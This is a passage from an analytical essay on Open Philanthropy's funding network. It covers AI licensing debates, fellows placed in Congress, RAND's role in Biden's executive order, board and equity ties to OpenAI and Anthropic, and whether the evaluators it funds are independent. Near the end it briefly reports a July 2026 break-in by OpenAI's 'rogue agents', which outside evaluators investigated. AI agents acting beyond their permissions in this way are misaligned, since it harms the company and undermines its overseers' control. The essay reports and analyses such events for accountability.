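Critics who make this complaint also assume that the catastrophic risks are remote. If they are not, moving some attention towards them was helpful. Disclosure rules can't settle the dispute over influence, because it is partly about who was right about AI.

### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

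Licensing was the policy critics most often connected with the network. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, recommended it to Congress, as did Alstott's plan, and Scharre favoured it too. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine claimed instead that rules aimed at the most advanced models would impose costs "specifically" on companies with vast resources, and so help start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems and would be exempt.

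Whether licensing favours big companies depends largely on which models the law covers. Suppose that getting and keeping a licence costs $20 million a year. That is 0.4% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year, and 20% of the budget of a rival that spends $100 million. If the law covers both, it favours the bigger company, as Raji said. If it covers only the most capable models, the smaller company pays nothing as long as it builds weaker ones, as Levine argued, but it has to find the $20 million once it tries to catch up with the leaders. Levine was therefore right about start-ups that keep to weaker models, and Raji about those that hope to compete with the leaders. Officials would also have to grant the licence, and delay or favouritism on their part could hurt a newcomer more than the fee.

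The AI companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". This disagreement makes it hard to treat licensing as simply the AI industry's project, or Open Philanthropy's grantees as speaking for the industry.

### What changed in law and policy

Fellows worked close to legislation. Open Philanthropy told applicants on its website that those in Congress would help with "drafting legislation", and two Horizon fellows attended the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes AI research provisions. The committee later hired that fellow full-time. Heinrich's office said that his fellow always worked under senior aides. Blumenthal's office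 would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

None of this shows that a fellow wrote a particular clause or changed the outcome of a vote. This is only mildly reassuring, because offices rarely disclose who drafted what. POGO could link two energy fellows to a specific bill in 2016 only because a senator thanked them by name. Even a fellow who drafts a clause may just be doing what the senator asked.

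The case that RAND had influence is stronger. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND had helped to write Biden's executive order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised that report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report to the government. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. RAND's spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher told Politico that making those recommendations had turned RAND from a source of technical help into an "influence operation". Some RAND employees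 were also uneasy, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with Bordelon.

Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House before Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants, so they already had contacts there and presumably didn't need a donor to tell them what to think. The grants gave them money to spend on AI policy at Matheny's discretion. Berger later listed the executive order among the things his grantees had contributed to, so it would be hard for Open Philanthropy to deny any part in it. The White House was free to ignore RAND, and the order was in one respect milder than Alstott's plan, since section 4 required reports rather than licences. Think tanks routinely advise the government in Washington, but the practice is less comfortable when the public learns who supplied the drafts only because a reporter found out.

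Cruz had begun his inquiry in July 2024, as the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He wrote to four federal agencies to ask which of their staff had come through the Personnel Act and what they did. He noted that agencies did not have to report such assignments to the government's personnel office, which is a fair complaint. His letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cited Bordelon's October investigation. But Cruz attributed the funding to "large AI technology companies", though most of it came from a philanthropist, and in his letter to RAND he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. Neither letter mentioned a rule that a Horizon fellow had changed.

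### The charge in 2025 and 2026

Horizon kept growing, and by December 2025 its programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), which draws on Horizon's own annual review. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

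That article shifted the complaint from licensing to export controls on advanced chips. Horizon's profiles described one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the agency that runs them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Many national security hawks also support the policy, so Banks may have needed no persuading. Someone close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagreed about export controls and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

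In April 2026 the paper turned to CSET in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny, CSET's founding director, had used the Personnel Act to bring Ben Buchanan from CSET into the Biden White House, where he helped design the chip controls. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered his salary, not Open Philanthropy. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The paper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

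By September 2026 senior officials in the Trump administration were attacking the whole effective altruism movement. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quoted a Defense Department post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". They described the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before those worries led to laws. In 2023 Raji and Venkatasubramanian had wanted more regulation of AI companies and feared that Open Philanthropy's network would obstruct it. By 2026 people who wanted less regulation were using much the same evidence about grants and job histories.

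Some of the newer links are very weak. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student-run Stanford Review, argued that effective altruists had orchestrated the campaign to slow AI development. It linked the campaign to Coefficient Giving partly through Page Hedley, who leads a non-profit that helped to organise an open letter by AI company employees. Hedley also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. This connects Hedley to a grantee, but it does not show that Coefficient Giving had anything to do with the letter.

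## Did ties to OpenAI and Anthropic compromise Open Philanthropy's independence?

Open Philanthropy had direct ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff sat on both boards, Karnofsky's wife held equity in both companies, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. By contrast, the Stanford Review could connect Coefficient Giving to its target only through intermediaries.

How much harm these ties did depends on whether Open Philanthropy disclosed them, whether the people involved recused themselves from decisions, and whether the ties changed any grant. Open Philanthropy was candid about them at first and less so later. Outsiders know almost nothing about who recused themselves from which decisions. The ties were visibly part of the reasoning for one grant, to OpenAI.

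### How the ties built up

In 2017, OpenAI was a non-profit less than two years old. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote on its grant page that it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work it funded.

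The same page ended with a disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived "in the same house as Holden". Karnofsky was "engaged to Dario's sister Daniela". OpenAI later made both Amodeis vice-presidents, though there is no evidence that Karnofsky was involved.

Moskovitz also had business links to OpenAI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* noted that Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and that Asana and OpenAI later shared a board member.

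In late 2020 the Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing the conflict of interest that his wife's new company created. That year Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic. The investment was his own and not an Open Philanthropy grant, but Karnofsky then led Open Philanthropy's AI work and was married to Anthropic's president.

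By October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was one of Anthropic's four directors. He has since left the board. Jason Matheny of RAND joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, a few months after Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND. The trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) the company filed before selling shares to the public. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's role on the trust for conflicts and that he had no financial interest.

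### Disclosure and recusal

The 2017 disclosure was unusually frank, but in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI page appeared, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones. It said some had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that were already public knowledge or important to the case for a grant.

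Privacy is a fair concern when the relationship is a friendship or a former romance, but Open Philanthropy could have protected it by publishing a note, without names, that said only that the investigator was close to someone senior at the grantee. After the change, a reader who found no disclosure on a grant page couldn't tell whether there was anything to disclose. Karnofsky's own ties stayed public, partly because he kept mentioning them, so the change mostly hid those of less prominent staff.

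The internal rules were stricter. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy, as summarised in 2025, requires staff who investigate grants to list their relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team decides how to handle each serious conflict. It can have the investigator disclose it to the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant. One example of a conflict in the summary is a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

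Recusal is only the strictest of several remedies under the policy, and the public doesn't learn which one the lawyers chose. The policy also suits junior staff better than it would have suited Karnofsky in 2017, when he was one of the two people who approved grants. The OpenAI page does not mention a recusal, which would have been odd because much of what Open Philanthropy was paying for was a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board.

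Muehlhauser's case is different because he was recommending AI policy grants while he was a director of Anthropic, a company that AI policy would affect. Levine said for Open Philanthropy that Muehlhauser held "no financial interest" in Anthropic. That addresses personal gain, but he also had duties as a director. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, those duties included balancing stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. It is unclear whether Muehlhauser stepped back from any grants because of his board role.

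The policy summary covers staff but does not mention the donors' investments. A programme officer with no personal link to Anthropic would still have known that Moskovitz owned part of it.

### Did the ties change a grant?

The OpenAI grant is the best candidate for a case where such ties compromised Open Philanthropy's independence. Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to a company at the forefront of AI research, and judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that aim best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked at OpenAI, and it did not say which advisers it had asked. It also counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs in the grant's favour, because they would help the organisations communicate.

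The ties helped OpenAI's case, by Open Philanthropy's own account. Money is an unlikely motive, since OpenAI had no shares to own in 2017, and trust is a much more likely one. A funder that wants influence inside a company needs people there who will listen, and Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. But a reviewer with no friends at OpenAI might have questioned more closely whether a board seat was worth $30 million, and what would happen to Open Philanthropy's influence once it no longer held the seat.

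Levine said in 2023 that the grant was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment". It was not an equity investment, but calling it support for AI safety work is generous. The money was general support for an organisation that, as Open Philanthropy wrote at the time, mostly worked on advancing the state of the art.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued more broadly that many institutions in effective altruism did not want to fund public advocacy of a pause because it could weaken their influence with AI companies.

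Some evidence supports this. Open Philanthropy valued access, and had called close involvement with a leading AI company one of its most effective options. Karnofsky's 2023 project also depended on the companies' goodwill. Announcing it in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) said he wanted safety standards practical enough that major AI companies would probably sign on. A funder pursuing that plan would have had an obvious reason not to pay for protests against those companies.

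Open Philanthropy did fund some public warnings. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a statement in May 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. This is weak evidence against Elmore's criticism, because prominent people at the AI companies signed the statement and Open Philanthropy lost no access to the companies over it.

The evidence does not include a rejected application in which a grantmaker cited access as the reason. A grantmaker could also have turned down a pause campaign because it seemed hopeless or likely to backfire. Elmore's claim is plausible as a description of Open Philanthropy's strategy, but unproven for any particular grant. It is still more convincing than the claim that Open Philanthropy's staff were trying to make money, because they wrote about wanting access.

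### Karnofsky's replies

In February 2023, the forum user Ofer asked Karnofsky how he would handle his conflicts of interest while working on standards for AI companies. Ofer worried that companies would write weak rules for themselves to head off stronger ones from governments, and that people with a stake in the companies would go along with this through self-deception rather than deliberately.

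Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that she had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict. He also said that he was only giving advice, that he might limit himself to that permanently, and that he might decide he couldn't work on standards at all. He added that AI company employees would contribute to the same discussions with a more direct conflict than his.

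The pledge reduced what the couple stood to gain, but the remaining 20% is still worth billions of dollars. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders now say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That 80% comes to $112 billion at the price of the company's stock market listing in November 2026. The founders' stakes are nearly equal, so each is worth about $20 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion.

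Karnofsky now has a small holding in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that Daniela Amodei's 241 million shares include about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky, her husband. They are worth at most $22 million at the listing price.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, intending to end the confusion about his role in its grants. Apart from the board seat he kept for a while, his departure removed the concern about future grants, but it couldn't resolve questions about those he had already overseen.

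A reader of *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* answered that the conflict was more alarming if he was going to influence national policy, and guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose from an AI pause. Had he considered turning the equity into cash? Karnofsky said his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of it, and gave three reasons:

- The decision was hers, not his.
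- The equity carried important voting rights, so giving it up could affect how Anthropic was governed.
- It would make little difference to the conflict, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president.

The first reason is true and explains why he couldn't remove the conflict, but it doesn't make the conflict smaller. The voting argument was reasonable in 2024 but looks weaker now. Before the listing, Anthropic arranged to give a company controlled by its founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The founders can presumably now sell many of their ordinary shares and keep that control. All seven were named as sellers in the listing, though the October filing left the amounts blank.

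The last reason is only partly right. Selling would not have made Karnofsky impartial, but someone whose household could lose billions of dollars because of a policy has a bigger conflict of interest than someone whose spouse could lose a job.

Karnofsky wrote that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away", and that people would have to weigh it for themselves when they read his arguments. He added that he had said publicly that "the world would pause AI development if it were all up to me", and that he made sure the people he dealt with knew this. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect.

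Karnofsky's repeated statement that he would pause AI carries some weight, because it must have been uncomfortable to make as the husband of an AI company's president. But he was describing what he would do if he decided everything. In practice he worked on a conditional version, in which companies commit in advance to pause if their models become dangerous before adequate protections are ready. His claim about the equity is also open to doubt, for the same reason as in the licensing dispute. A rule that costs Anthropic money can still help it if the rule costs its competitors more.

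Nine months later he went to work on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company did not announce the hire but confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025) for *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, saying that he reported to Jared Kaplan, one of his wife's co-founders. He had gone from advising on industry-wide standards to working on one company's version of them. His employer is now clear, but the move makes Ofer's question about 2023 look more reasonable in hindsight.

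Joe Carlsmith, who had led the team that examined the assumptions behind Open Philanthropy's AI work, also left in October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A grantmaker who hopes to work at a company one day has a reason to go easy on it. But the moves could just as well come from a sincere belief that Anthropic is a good place to work on safety, and neither man's move shows that a grant changed.

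### What happened to Moskovitz's stake

In 2023 Moskovitz backed up Levine's denial of a financial motive by promising that any returns from Anthropic would go "back into our philanthropic work".

Moskovitz and Tuna went further in early 2025 and moved their whole Anthropic stake into a non-profit, so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The New York Times revealed this on 19 November 2026, the day of the listing, in a report that Jacobine (2026) reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Moskovitz, who had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing".

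The transfer largely answers the accusation of personal greed, and a man protecting the share price would be very unlikely to have said so that day. But the philanthropic interest remains. If Anthropic's shares double, the non-profit can give away twice as much from them, and people who think their grants may prevent a catastrophe could care about that even more than about getting rich.

Levine would not name the non-profit. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, had claimed in September that it was the Good Ventures Foundation, and that its stake had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion. That growth is plausible, since investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025 and nearly $1 trillion by June 2026, which would turn $500 million into roughly $8 billion before allowing for newly issued shares. But the holder's name and the starting figure are unconfirmed.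 The latest tax return on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year to June 2024, which ended before the transfer.

Naming the holder would let outsiders check whether a grantee's funder also owns part of the company the grantee is examining, instead of leaving them to guess as Bass did.

### Can evaluators funded this way be independent?

The stake matters most for third-party evaluators, which test an AI company's models or review its safety claims. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to investigate the July 2026 break-in by its agents, Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR, another evaluator, spent six days at its offices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* described the financial background and Berger's defence of it. Berger argued that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, that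 governments move slowly, and that the American and British AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff, so philanthropy could do the job until regulators were ready.

That is a good argument for paying evaluators, but not for paying them with AI shares. The likely direction of any bias also depends on which company is being evaluated. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so a funder with Anthropic stock would, if anything, gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. An investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test of Redwood's independence. The size of the grant, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024, may help Redwood stay independent. If it gets the money regardless of what it publishes, it could displease the funder and still have enough to operate for some years.

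METR's position became more important in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing this. Bass responded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is also harshly critical, but it describes the relationship more accurately. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal.

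METR is indirectly linked to Moskovitz's money. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded, and has since mostly avoided taking Open Philanthropy's money. But $10 million of its recent funding came from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if it didn't, METR's budget depends partly on a donor whose wealth includes, or recently included, Anthropic stock.

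The personal ties may be a bigger problem than the money. METR acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Several of its staff used to work at Coefficient Giving. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to turn down the audit, and that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to watch a company that employs thousands.

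Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes. A different donor would not fix that, since an evaluator with no link to Moskovitz would still need the company's permission. Only a law or a binding contract could stop a company from cutting off an evaluator whose findings it disliked. The conflicts of interest would be easier to deal with, and Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review them publicly.
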